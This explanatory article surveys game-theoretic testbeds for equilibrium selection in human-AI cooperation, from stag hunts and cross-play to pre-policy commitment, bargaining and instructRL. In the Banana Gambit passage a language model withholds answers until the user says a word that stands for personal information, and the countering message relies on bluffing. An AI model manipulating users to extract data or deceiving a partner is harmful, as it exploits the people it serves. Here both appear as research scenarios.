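# Testbeds for equilibrium selection in human-AI cooperative tasks

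## Why a shared task can have several stable solutions

Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable pattern of behaviour people or machines reach, or should reach, when a shared task allows several. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A person and a kitchen robot can split the work so that the robot chops and the person cooks, or the other way round. Both arrangements are stable because neither side gains by switching roles alone, but one may suit the person much worse. Researchers study such situations in testbeds, which are simulated tasks for comparing methods under controlled conditions. They apply an intervention (a deliberate change to training, information, commitments or rewards) and check which arrangement the pair reaches.

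### Two equally good conventions

Two agents meet in a corridor, and each must keep left or keep right without knowing what the other will do. Each receives a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both players always receive the same amount, so this is a common-payoff game. (Assistance games, in which only the human knows the goal, belong to the same family.)

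A best response is a strategy that does as well as any other against a given partner strategy. Against a partner who keeps left, keeping left earns 10 and keeping right earns 0, so left is the best response to left. Likewise, right is the best response to right. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Left-left and right-right are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin, and each expects to earn 5 whichever side they choose. This equilibrium is unstable because if one player becomes even slightly more likely to keep left, left becomes strictly better for the other.

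Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, define a convention as one of multiple possible equilibria in a coordination game. What keeps it going is that everyone expects it. They call two conventions incompatible if one player's part of the first, combined with the partner's part of the second, is not an equilibrium. Left against right fails in exactly this way, since either player could gain 10 by switching. Their test gives only a yes or a no. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add a size. Write $J(\pi, \pi')$ for the reward that strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ earn together. Two conventions are then incompatible by a margin $\delta$ if every pairing across them satisfies

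$$J(\pi, \pi') \le \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \delta.$$

In the corridor the margin is 10, the whole reward.

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they have led to reward. In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself or its training partners. Self-play training looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint reward, and here two pairs tie. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" leaves the game unchanged, so the rewards can't break the tie, and random starting values and early luck determine which pair the agents learn. A better optimiser or longer training doesn't help, because both conventions already earn the maximum reward.

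The problem appears in cross-play, where researchers pair agents that were trained separately. If each training run ends in left or right with equal probability, two agents from different runs match half the time, so they score 5 on average, compared with 10 in self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Robots from separate runs likewise crash half the time.

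The figure of 5 depends on the even split. If each run ends in left with probability $q$, the cross-play average is $10(q^2 + (1-q)^2)$, which is 8.2 at $q = 0.9$. A good cross-play score can therefore come from a bias that all the runs share, which doesn't help a partner without that bias.

Cross-play is mainly an easy way to test zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training and with no time to practise. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, frame it as a problem for designers who build agents independently and may agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the strategies it produces. Unlike an agent from another training run, a person arrives with habits, so some researchers test with a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person and is usually trained to imitate recorded play. The agent can then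 learn a best response to the proxy, but that response is only as good as the imitation. If the proxy keeps left and real people keep right, the agent scores 10 in the test and 0 in use. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, consider mutually incompatible equilibria the main challenge in using reinforcement learning for human-AI coordination, because people often prefer particular equilibria and unguided training can end in any of them.

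### A better equilibrium and a safer one

In the corridor, it doesn't matter which convention the players follow, as long as they both follow the same one. In the stag hunt, one convention is better for both players. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the version below, each player gets 10 if both choose joint work, a player who tries joint work without the partner gets 0, and a player who works alone always gets 7.

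| | Partner works jointly | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Work jointly** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Work alone** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

The two stable outcomes are again both players working together and both working alone. A player who abandons joint work drops from 10 to 7, and a player who attempts it while the partner works alone drops from 7 to 0.

Suppose a player believes that the partner will join in with probability $p$. Joint work has an expected payoff of $10p$, and working alone yields 7 whatever the partner does, so joint work is better only if $p > 0.7$. A player who is 60 per cent sure that the partner will join in should work alone, since a certain 7 is better than an expected 6, even though both would get more by working together.

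The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two attractions. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every other equilibrium is worse for at least one player and better for none; here that is joint work. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about the partner. In a symmetric two-by-two game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Joint work then earns an average of 5 and working alone earns 7, so working alone is risk dominant. The threshold of 0.7 implies the same result because it is above one half. Their general test multiplies the two players' losses from deviating unilaterally, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The product is 7 × 7 = 49 for working alone and 3 × 3 = 9 for joint work. There is no settled view on which criterion should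 take priority. Harsanyi and Selten favoured payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

For other payoffs, let $a$ be the reward for joint work, $b$ the reward for working alone while the partner attempts joint work, $c$ the reward for attempting it without the partner, and $d$ the reward when both work alone. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{d-c}{(a-b)+(d-c)}.$$

A harsher penalty for being let down raises the threshold. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives an example with $a=4$, $b=3$ and $d=1$, where the threshold is 0.5 at $c=0$ and 0.9 at $c=-8$. The paper also proves that policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning, has a very low probability of reaching the stag equilibrium when $c$ is low. A larger payoff at the better equilibrium does not necessarily lower the threshold. In a game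 from *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020), each player gets $2M$ at the better equilibrium, and a player who deviates alone gets $2M-1$. The threshold is two thirds for any $M$, because the difference between these payoffs is always 1.

Self-play can settle for 7 even though it controls both players, because each player learns from its own payoff given what the partner does at that moment. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute this to the early phase of training, when the partner does not yet hunt effectively, so hunting earns little and both agents learn to avoid it. The set of starting points from which learning ends in a given equilibrium is called that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of choosing joint work, it earns 5 on average, compared with 7 for the alternative, and both drift away from joint work.

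When two players start with different probabilities of choosing joint work, the outcome can depend on how quickly each one adjusts. Under replicator dynamics, a simple model in which an action gains probability according to its payoff advantage, a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.6 ends in joint work, because the second player's probability rises enough before the first player's falls too far. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.3 ends up working alone. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives an exact result for a stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, where the basin of the better equilibrium covers about 26 per cent of all starting points. The same calculation with a threshold of 0.7 gives about 22 per cent.

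This tendency has exceptions. In a gridworld stag hunt from *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), all the baseline methods, which train against a growing population of strategies, learned to catch the stag. Only the method designed to avoid risk gathered plants.

The safe equilibrium can also be a reasonable choice when a partner is unreliable. In the dynamic stag hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), raising the agents' risk aversion lowered team returns in self-play from about 60 to about 20. But when the partner's behaviour became noisy, the cautious agents kept most of their return, while the returns of the less risk-averse agents fell sharply. In the game above, a player committed to joint work earns less than 7 on average once the partner fails more than 30 per cent of the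 time. Whether an assistant should aim for the stag therefore depends on how reliable its partner is, which the payoff table doesn't show.

### What a testbed must contain

A testbed needs more than one equilibrium to be informative about equilibrium selection. It also needs a lower payoff, either for mismatched conventions or for reaching the worse equilibrium, and a way to measure which equilibrium the pair reached.

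Even a popular benchmark has trouble meeting the first requirement. Overcooked is a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and researchers had often interpreted poor cross-play in it as a coordination problem. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy game to show how that interpretation can be wrong. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights a bulb whose number is odd or even depending on the animal, so Bob can always identify the animal without a convention about which button Alice presses. Agents from separate self-play runs still failed together, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice scored perfectly with every partner.

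Gessler and colleagues then retrained Overcooked agents in self-play, starting episodes from situations that had come up in mixed pairings. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in the Forced Coordination kitchen and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that the gap comes largely from unfamiliar situations, which is convincing for Forced Coordination. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, however, 71 of the original 118 points remained. They suspect that two strategies are equally viable there, so some real incompatibility may be left. Their replacement benchmark can hide the recipe from one cook, which makes the pair depend on signals. In one simple kitchen of this kind, the same retraining cut the gap only from 210 to 176.

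A testbed with equally good conventions, as in the corridor, can expose mismatches but cannot show whether an agent settles too early. Testing that requires conventions that differ in value. Sriraman and colleagues tested agents with computer programs as partners. When the conventions were unequal, they found that existing methods committed to the first convention they shared with a partner, even when the partner could also follow a better one. Their own agent tried for a better convention first. It gained 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and lost up to 5 per cent with rigid ones, because the attempt wasted time. They report that the methods perform equally well when all conventions have the same payoff, although their results include a lead of about 14 points with adaptable partners in an equal-payoff matrix game.

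An average score is a poor measure of which equilibrium a pair reached. A corridor average of 5 could mean that the agents follow clashing conventions, so half the pairs match perfectly and half fail completely, or that the agents have no conventions and each tosses a coin. A cross-play matrix, which lists the score of every agent with every other, distinguishes these cases. Sriraman and colleagues group agents whose rows in the matrix look alike and treat each group as a convention. They acknowledge that this method uses only rewards; adding records of what the agents did could give a finer picture.

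### Kinds of intervention

Researchers have tried to move pairs from one equilibrium to another in several ways:

- They change the rewards, as Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, did when they proved that agents who also value the partner's payoff have a larger basin for joint hunting (in the game above, paying each player the average of the two payoffs lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.35).
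- They change the learning rule so that it takes account of the partner's learning, which in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) enlarged the cooperative basin of a stag hunt from 27.0 to 42.6 per cent of starting points.
- They change the training partners, either by adding partners with varied abilities or, as Hu and colleagues do, by relabelling the partner's actions at random so that arbitrary conventions stop paying.
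- They supply a few samples of how the existing group behaves, and training then leans towards that group's convention.
- They let a person describe the preferred strategy in plain language before training starts.
- They fix one agent's strategy in advance and show it to the others, a device called a pre-policy, so that a person who sees an assistant committed to joint work can put $p$ at 1 and join in.

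## A household game and a gridworld in which the assistant commits first

With a pre-policy, a person knows in advance what a robot will do and doesn't have to guess. In *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a pre-policy to lead a person and an AI system to the equilibrium that the person prefers. They explain the idea with a household game and test it in a gridworld and in two kinds of conversation between language models.

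### Two ways to share the housework

A person and a robot have rubbish to take out, a job that needs two workers. The person can attempt it or hire outside help, and the robot can join in or cook. If both take out the rubbish, each gets 2. Hiring help is worth 1 to the person, and cooking is worth 1 to the robot. The person gets 0 if they attempt the job alone, and the robot gets 0 if it joins in when the person has hired help. In each cell below, the person's payoff comes first.

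| | Robot joins in | Robot cooks |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes out the rubbish** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Person hires help** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Liu and colleagues don't state what the robot gets when the person tries alone. The 1 in the table is based on the assumption that cooking is worth the same whatever the person does.

The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. If both take out the rubbish, a player who switches alone gets 1 instead of 2. If the person hires help and the robot cooks, a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium, which the paper omits. Suppose the robot joins in with probability $p$. The person then expects $2p$ from attempting the job and 1 from hiring help, which are equal at $p = 1/2$. The robot's payoffs have the same structure, so it is an equilibrium for each player to choose either option with probability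 $1/2$. They then collaborate only a quarter of the time, and each expects 1, the same as from working separately.

This is a stag hunt in which neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Each player loses 1 by switching alone from either equilibrium, so the product of the losses is 1 × 1 at both. Under replicator dynamics, the pair ends in collaboration if their starting probabilities of choosing it add up to more than 1, which is true of half of all starting points. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 0.7, only about 22 per cent of starting points led to the better equilibrium.

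Which equilibrium is risk dominant depends on the exact payoffs. If a failed attempt gave the person −1 instead of 0, the person would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the robot would collaborate, and separate work would become risk dominant. The robot's payoff when the person tries alone is unstated, but if it were 0, collaboration would be risk dominant. The household game therefore clearly illustrates two equilibria, but it can't show how hard it is to move a pair from one to the other.

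### What changes when the robot commits

If the designers fix the robot on joining in and the person knows it, attempting the job earns the person 2 and hiring help earns 1, so the person takes out the rubbish. The bottom-right cell can't occur because the robot no longer cooks. Only the person now has a choice to make, and it has a single best answer. The commitment doesn't have to be complete. If the robot is known to join in 60 per cent of the time, the attempt earns the person an expected 1.2, which is still more than the 1 from hiring help.

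The timing is essential. If the person has already booked the help when the designers reprogram the robot, the pair lands in the bottom-left cell, where the person gets 1 and the robot 0. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, stress this distinction: players who choose their strategies after learning of an intervention can adapt to it, and players who chose earlier can't. The "pre" in pre-policy refers to this order. ("Policy" is the usual word for a strategy in this literature.)

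Liu and colleagues describe the intervention with a structural causal game, a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what influences what. In the household game, arrows run from the two decisions to an outcome and from the outcome to the two payoffs. Each player also has a node for the strategy behind the decision, and arrows between these strategy nodes show whose strategy a player takes into account. A rationality relation lists which strategies count as reasonable responses to that information. If "reasonable" means "best response", the combinations in which every player's strategy is reasonable are the Nash equilibria.

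A pre-policy intervention replaces one player's rationality relation, here the robot's, with a fixed strategy. It also removes the arrows into the robot's strategy node, because a committed robot no longer reacts to what the person plans. The arrows out of the node stay, so the person still responds to the robot. Before the intervention, each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Afterwards, only the person's strategy depends on the other player's.

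The paper measures the result as a causal effect. Let $Y=y$ be the outcome that the person wants, let $\pi$ be a set of strategies with one for each player, and let $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})$ and $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})$ be the equilibria before and after the intervention. The effect of a pre-policy $\pi^{pre}$ is

$$\Delta_{CE}(\pi^{pre}, Y=y) = \int_{\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})} P(Y=y \mid \pi)\, P^{\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{I}}}(\pi)\, d\pi \;-\; \int_{\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})} P(Y=y \mid \pi)\, P^{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)\, d\pi .$$

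Each integral is an average over equilibria. It weights the chance of the desired outcome in an equilibrium by the chance that the players reach that equilibrium. Suppose that, left alone, the household ends in collaboration with probability 0.5, in separate work with probability 0.4 and in the mixed equilibrium with probability 0.1. The chance of seeing the two collaborate is then

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.525.$$

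With the robot committed it is 1, so the causal effect is 0.475.

The three starting probabilities in this example are invented. They can't be calculated from the payoff table because they depend on how the players learn and what they expect at the start. In a household that already collaborates nine times out of ten, the same commitment would have an effect of about 0.1. To report a causal effect, researchers would first have to observe how often pairs reach each equilibrium without help, and none of the paper's three experiments does this.

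### Searching for a pre-policy

In the household game it is obvious what the robot should commit to. For larger tasks, Liu and colleagues propose a search. The second integral doesn't depend on the pre-policy, so maximising the causal effect amounts to maximising the chance of the desired outcome once the pre-policy is in place. That chance is

$$\sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid do(\pi^{pre}))\, P(Y=y \mid \pi),$$

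where $do(\pi^{pre})$ means that the designers have imposed the pre-policy. The first factor describes how the other players respond to it. The search runs as follows:

1. The designers name the outcome they want and set starting values for a "meta pre-policy", a probability distribution over candidate pre-policies with parameters $\theta$.
2. The program draws a candidate from this distribution.
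3. It calculates the probability of the desired outcome from the formula above, using the other players' best responses to the candidate.
4. It works out how a small change in $\theta$ would alter that probability and moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until training ends, and returns the improved distribution.

The household game shows why the program searches over a distribution of candidates. Let the candidates be robots that join in with probability $r$. The person hires help if $r$ is below 1/2 and attempts the job if it is above, so the probability of collaboration is 0 below 1/2 and $r$ above it. A program that started at $r = 0.3$ and adjusted $r$ directly would have no gradient to follow, because small changes in $r$ leave the probability of collaboration at 0. A program that draws many values of $r$ will sometimes draw one above 1/2, which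 produces collaboration, and then shift the distribution towards such values.

Jumps like the one at 1/2 also explain a technical condition in the paper's existence result. The paper proves that some pre-policy maximises the causal effect if the set of pre-policies is closed and bounded and the probability of the outcome is upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity roughly means that the probability takes the higher value at a jump. In the household game, this holds if an indifferent person attempts the job. Even the best pre-policy may have no effect. If a person preferred hired help no matter what the robot did, every pre-policy would score 0, so each would be a maximum.

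Step 3 is the most demanding because it requires a model of how the human will respond to each commitment, $P(\pi \mid do(\pi^{pre}))$, even though Liu and colleagues present their approach as a way to bypass complicated models of the human. They acknowledge that the algorithm needs agents whose strategies have been learned beforehand. With a real person, those strategies would have to come from a human proxy or an assumption of perfect rationality, and errors in the proxy or assumption would carry over into the search.

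### Equilibria that disappear and equilibria that appear

Fixing one player's strategy creates a new game for the others, and it can have fewer pure equilibria than the original. The paper's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with a judge who sets the rules. At first the judge gives both players 3 points if they choose the same gesture, so rock-rock, paper-paper and scissors-scissors are all pure equilibria. A pre-policy then commits the judge to the ordinary rules, under which a tie earns nothing. Whichever gesture a player settles on, the opponent can now beat it, so no pure equilibrium remains. Randomising evenly over the three gestures is an equilibrium, but it makes the outcome of each round unpredictable.

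This can't happen with one person and one committed assistant. Once the assistant's strategy is fixed, the person chooses among a finite number of options, at least one of which must be best. It can happen when two or more players besides the assistant respond to each other, as when an assistant serves a household or a team.

A pre-policy can also create an equilibrium where there was none. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise freely. But a player who makes several decisions may be unable to coordinate the randomness across them, for instance because they forget an earlier one. The paper restricts players to behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision, so an equilibrium may not exist. In its example, one player makes decisions A and B, another makes decision D, and the best strategy for each decision depends on the others in a cycle. Fixing the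 strategies for A and B breaks the cycle and guarantees an equilibrium.

The general proposition is sound, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. A and B are the first player's only decisions, so fixing both leaves one player with one choice. The result would matter more in a game where a partial commitment removed the circularity and several people still had decisions to make. In the household game, each player decides once, so an equilibrium exists with or without a pre-policy.

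### The gridworld with movable barriers

The first experiment has three agents on a grid. A blue agent, representing the human, must reach a green square in as few steps as possible. The other two, yellow and red, are barriers that can move. The pre-policy is a pair of numbers that sets the red barrier's position, which the blue agent observes before planning its route. Before the intervention, the blue agent goes to one green square. Afterwards, the red barrier blocks the way to the bottom-right corner, and the blue agent heads for the green square at the top right. Liu and colleagues call the new arrangement the optimal equilibrium.

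The grid has many equilibria simply because both barriers always earn zero, so neither can gain by moving. Any placement of the barriers, combined with the blue agent's shortest route around them, is an equilibrium. On a grid with 20 free cells, two stationary barriers can be placed in 20 × 19 = 380 ways, so there are at least that many equilibria. In the household game, a robot that leaves the collaboration loses 1. After the commitment ends, the household pair would keep collaborating, since neither gains by leaving, whereas a barrier would lose nothing by moving.

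The agents also cannot fail to coordinate, because the blue agent sees where the barriers are. The grid therefore has no counterpart to the outcome in which the person attempts the job while the robot cooks. If the barriers received even a small share of the blue agent's reward, most of the 380 equilibria would probably disappear, because a barrier in the way would gain by moving.

It's also unclear how the new route is better. Placing an obstacle in front of one green square can't shorten the shortest route, so the blue agent can benefit only if the red barrier vacated a cell that had been blocking a better one. The paper attributes the change of route to the barrier, but the caption to its before-and-after pictures mentions that the blue agent was also in a new position. If both moved, the pictures don't isolate the effect of the pre-policy. The paper reports no path lengths, success rates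 or repeated runs for the grid, which it fairly calls an illustrative example.

### Bargaining and the Banana Gambit

The other two experiments use language models such as GPT-4. In both, unlike in the household game, the side that represents the human makes the commitment, and another language model responds.

In the bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller haggle in NegotiationArena, a benchmark for trading between language models. The object costs the seller 40 units of an invented currency, and without intervention it sells for about 46 on average. The pre-policy makes the buyer name a fixed price and ignore all counter-offers. The search for that price starts at 50, above the usual price. After each negotiation, a language model reads the record and raises or lowers the price by 1 or 3. Liu and colleagues give this model the average of 46 and instruct it to find out how low the price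 can go. Averaged over five runs of five adjustments each, the agreed price fell to about 40.

A stubborn buyer evidently gets a better price from this seller, but the buyer's gain of about 6 is the seller's loss, and at a price of 40 the seller makes nothing. Bargaining has many equilibria, because at any price both sides would accept, a buyer who will pay no more and a seller who will take no less are each making a best response. The two sides disagree about which equilibrium is best, so moving from 46 to 40 benefits the buyer but isn't an escape from an outcome that is bad for both. The paper argues that the agreed price is an equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing it alone, but it doesn't test this, for example by having the seller refuse and seeing whether the buyer then concedes.

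The Banana Gambit comes closer to modeling an assistant that protects a person. A language model called the Gambit answers questions while trying to make the user say "banana", which stands for giving away personal information. Without a pre-policy, the Gambit often withholds the answer until the user says the word. A second language model, acting for the user, therefore opens with a message. In the paper's illustration, this second model promises to say the word if the answer is good and asks for a direct reply. If the Gambit believes the promise, its best response is to answer well.

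Liu and colleagues compare no opening message, a message they wrote themselves, and a message that a language model developed through repeated feedback. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 for how informative they were.

| Question area | No pre-policy | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.00 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| Cooking | 6.80 | 8.20 | 6.80 |
| Fitness | 1.00 | 7.40 | 7.60 |
| Pet care | 7.60 | 7.00 | 7.70 |
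| **Mean as printed** | 4.1 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The four hand-written scores average 7.68, so the printed mean of 7.42 is probably an error, though it doesn't change the ranking. With the learned message, the science and fitness questions account for 12.7 of the 12.8 points gained across the four areas. In both, the Gambit had refused to answer without a message. Where it had already given an answer, the learned message made almost no difference.

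In pet care, the hand-written message lowered the score from 7.60 to 7.00. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 knows the subject well enough to answer without help, which may explain the high first score but not the drop. Their comments also contradict the grades, since they describe the answer without a message as lacking depth and the one with the hand-written message as comprehensive. The simplest reading is that GPT-4's grades are too unreliable for a difference of 0.6 to mean much.

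The appendix prints one question for each area. The conversations used a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, settings meant to remove randomness, and GPT-4 graded each answer ten times. The paper's margins of error therefore describe how much GPT-4's grades varied for the same answer. They don't indicate how well the messages would work with other questions or in other conversations.

It is also doubtful that commitment produced the improvement. The hand-written message asks for deep, clear answers and says that a special term will come in the third exchange, whether or not the answers are good. The learned message asks for detailed discussion and leaves open whether the keyword will ever appear. The promise in the illustration makes the reward depend on the quality of the answer, but neither of these messages does. The experiment didn't test a plain request to answer the question first,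 which might have worked as well. The score also doesn't cover the security goal. The Gambit obtains its target word if the user keeps the promise, but the method relies on bluffing if the user breaks it. The paper doesn't report how often the user said "banana".

### Leading, and being believed

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses a best response. The leader anticipates this response and picks the strategy with the highest payoff for the leader. A pre-policy involves the same order of moves, but its designers choose it to make the person's desired outcome as likely as possible, regardless of the committed agent's payoff.

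In the household game the two aims coincide. A robot that leads for its own benefit joins in, because it gets 2 for joining in and 1 for cooking. The aims differ if cooking is worth 3 to the robot. Cooking is then the robot's better choice whatever the person does, and the only equilibrium is for the person to hire help while the robot cooks. A Stackelberg leader would cook. A pre-policy could still commit the robot to joining in, and the person would still respond by taking out the rubbish and get 2. But this would not be equilibrium selection, because the robot would switch to cooking as soon as it was free to. A pre-policy selects among the original equilibria only if the strategy it fixes is also a best response to what the others then do.

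Forcing an outcome in this way may be acceptable for an assistant, because the robot's payoffs are numbers that its designers chose, and a household doesn't need to compensate a robot for the cooking it gave up. This reasoning may not hold for a human seller who receives a fixed offer at cost.

Commitment works only if the person sees and believes it. Suppose the robot announces that it will join in, and the person thinks the announcement is binding with probability $c$. If it isn't binding, the person expects the robot to join in with probability 0.2. The person's overall estimate of the probability that the robot will join in is $c + 0.2(1-c)$, which exceeds the threshold of 1/2 when $c$ is above 0.375. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 0.7, $c$ would have to be above 0.625. The person therefore has to trust the announcement most in the games where pairs are least likely to reach the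 better equilibrium without commitment.

The effect of an announcement that nobody believes also depends on the game. In the household game, the person hires help and gets 1, just as if the robot had cooked, and only the robot is worse off, though the payoffs don't account for the fact that nobody made dinner. An announcement there also needs little enforcement, because once the person acts on it, keeping the promise is the robot's best choice. In bargaining, by contrast, a buyer who has sworn to pay no more than 40 but would rather pay 46 than go without has a reason to give in if the seller refuses. The seller should therefore believe the buyer only if something prevents a change of mind, as the buyer's program does in the experiment.

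In the household game, a strategy is a single action, so a robot that waits by the bin makes its commitment visible. In a longer task, a strategy prescribes an action for every situation that might arise, but a person watching the robot sees only what it does in the situations that occur. Liu and colleagues let the other agents observe the fixed strategy directly or receive it as a message. None of their experiments included people, so the results don't show whether a person would notice, understand and trust the commitment. The section on small games that people play against adaptive machines covers leadership with human participants.

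### Steering one agent during joint training

A year later, five of the seven authors published a follow-up, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which avoids the question of belief by letting all the agents learn together. It renames the idea "pre-strategy intervention" and applies it to a single agent in a team. That agent receives an extra reward for behaving in a chosen way, and an added network turns its observations and this reward into a guiding signal. The other agents get no guidance and adapt to the guided agent as they train.

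In their example, two companies' robots share a warehouse, and each company can either organise its space well or move goods quickly. Both get 9 if both organise and 5 if both go for speed. If they differ, the one that organises gets 3 and the faster one gets 6. The stag hunt formula gives a threshold of 0.4, so the better equilibrium is also risk dominant and the problem is milder than in the housework game. If one company received a bonus of just over 2 for organising, that would be its best choice whatever the other did, and the other would then do best to organise too.

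The experiments are more substantial than those of 2024, with five training runs for each result. In one of them, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks. Rewarding one agent for approaching a fixed landmark leaves two of these assignments, and the formal definition allows for an intervention that only narrows the choice. Independent learners with the intervention did about as well at the task as agents trained with a method that coordinates their learning. In a variant where one agent was five times faster than the others, steering one of the slow agents helped slightly more than steering the fast one, which suggests that the choice of leader matters.

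The other main testbed is the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The steered agent loses a point if it hints about something else while its partner holds an unidentified 5. The agent learned to follow this rule. Liu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the team reached the preferred equilibrium, but the rule was part of the agent's reward, so its compliance mainly shows that the training worked. Agents that received the same reward without the added network also followed the rule but scored lower in the game, so the network as well as the convention must have contributed to the higher score.

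All the partners in these experiments learned alongside the steered agent, so the follow-up doesn't test partners who bring their own habits. It does test a milder challenge in Hanabi by adding noise to the agents' estimates of the cards. The steered teams kept their advantage when the noise was present in both training and testing. When it appeared only in testing, they scored about the same as teams whose agents shared one network, and the steered agent followed its convention no better than agents never rewarded for doing so.

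## The Say-Select game and instructions in plain language

Liu and colleagues had to define an extra reward to steer one agent in a team towards the behaviour they wanted. Hu and Sadigh let a person describe the behaviour in a sentence instead. Their method, instructRL, uses a language model to turn the sentence into a mild preference for some actions, which influences the equilibrium the agents learn. They demonstrate it in a small game called Say-Select and then in Hanabi, where people played with the trained agents.

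### Five balls and 120 ways to name them

Alice and Bob have five numbered balls in front of them. A random number of the balls are worth +1 and the rest are worth −1. Alice sees the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values. After each number, he either picks up a ball or quits. If he picks up a ball, both players receive its value, and the ball goes back on the table with a value of −1. Quitting ends the game.

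The rewards don't favour the obvious solution, in which Bob takes the ball whose number Alice says. The pair does just as well if "1" means ball 4 and "4" means ball 1, provided both know the code. There are 5! = 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, all equally good. If both players choose their codes at random, each number has a one in five chance of meaning the same ball to both, so on average they agree on one number. For any code Alice chooses, 44 of Bob's 120 possible codes agree with hers on none. If two balls are good and Alice names one of them, a Bob with a random code takes a good ball with probability 2/5, so his first pick earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, compared with 1 under a shared code.

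Bob also needs to know when to quit, which multiplies the number of possible codes. He remembers Alice's last two numbers. Once she has said 3, she has no reason to name that ball again, so a second 3 can mean "quit". Alternatively, 5 could mean "quit" after a 3, as long as a second 3 then means the ball that 5 would otherwise name. With five possible quit signals after each of five numbers, every naming code has at least 5⁵ = 3,125 variants. Bob therefore has at least 375,000 strategies that collect every good ball when Alice knows the code.

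### From a sentence to a learned strategy

In Say-Select only Bob gets an instruction: "I should select the same number as my partner." Alice learns from reward alone and adapts to him. Training uses the instruction as follows:

1. A simple program puts Bob's situation into words. If Alice has just said 3, the language model receives the instruction, followed by "My partner selected 3. So I should select".
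2. The language model, here the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, rates how likely each of six continuations is: the numbers 1 to 5 for the balls and 0 for quitting.
3. The program converts these ratings into probabilities. The result is a prior, written $p_{\text{LLM}}$, which expresses what Bob would probably do if he followed the instruction.
4. Bob learns by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward of each action, but he adds a bonus for actions that the prior favours when he chooses between them.

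Let $Q(\tau,a)$ be the estimated reward of action $a$ after observations $\tau$. The update is

$$Q(\tau_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(\tau_{t+1},a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_a\big[Q(\tau_{t+1},a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid\tau_{t+1})\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ is the weight of the instruction. The bonus influences which action Bob chooses, but it doesn't count as reward. $Q$ therefore remains an estimate of what the balls are worth.

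The weight in Say-Select is 0.25. If, to use invented numbers, the prior after Alice says 3 gives ball 3 a probability of 0.9 and every other action 0.02, ball 3 has a head start of 0.25 × ln(0.9/0.02), or about 0.95. At the beginning of training, when all the estimates are equal, this makes Bob take ball 3, and Alice learns that saying 3 gets her that ball. If she repeats the number, taking the ball again has a reward of −1 and quitting has a reward of 0. The difference of 1 is slightly larger than the head start, so Bob learns to quit. With a weight of 0.5, the head start would be 1.9, and a loss of 1 would no longer be enough to make him quit. With a weight close to zero, early luck could decide the code again.

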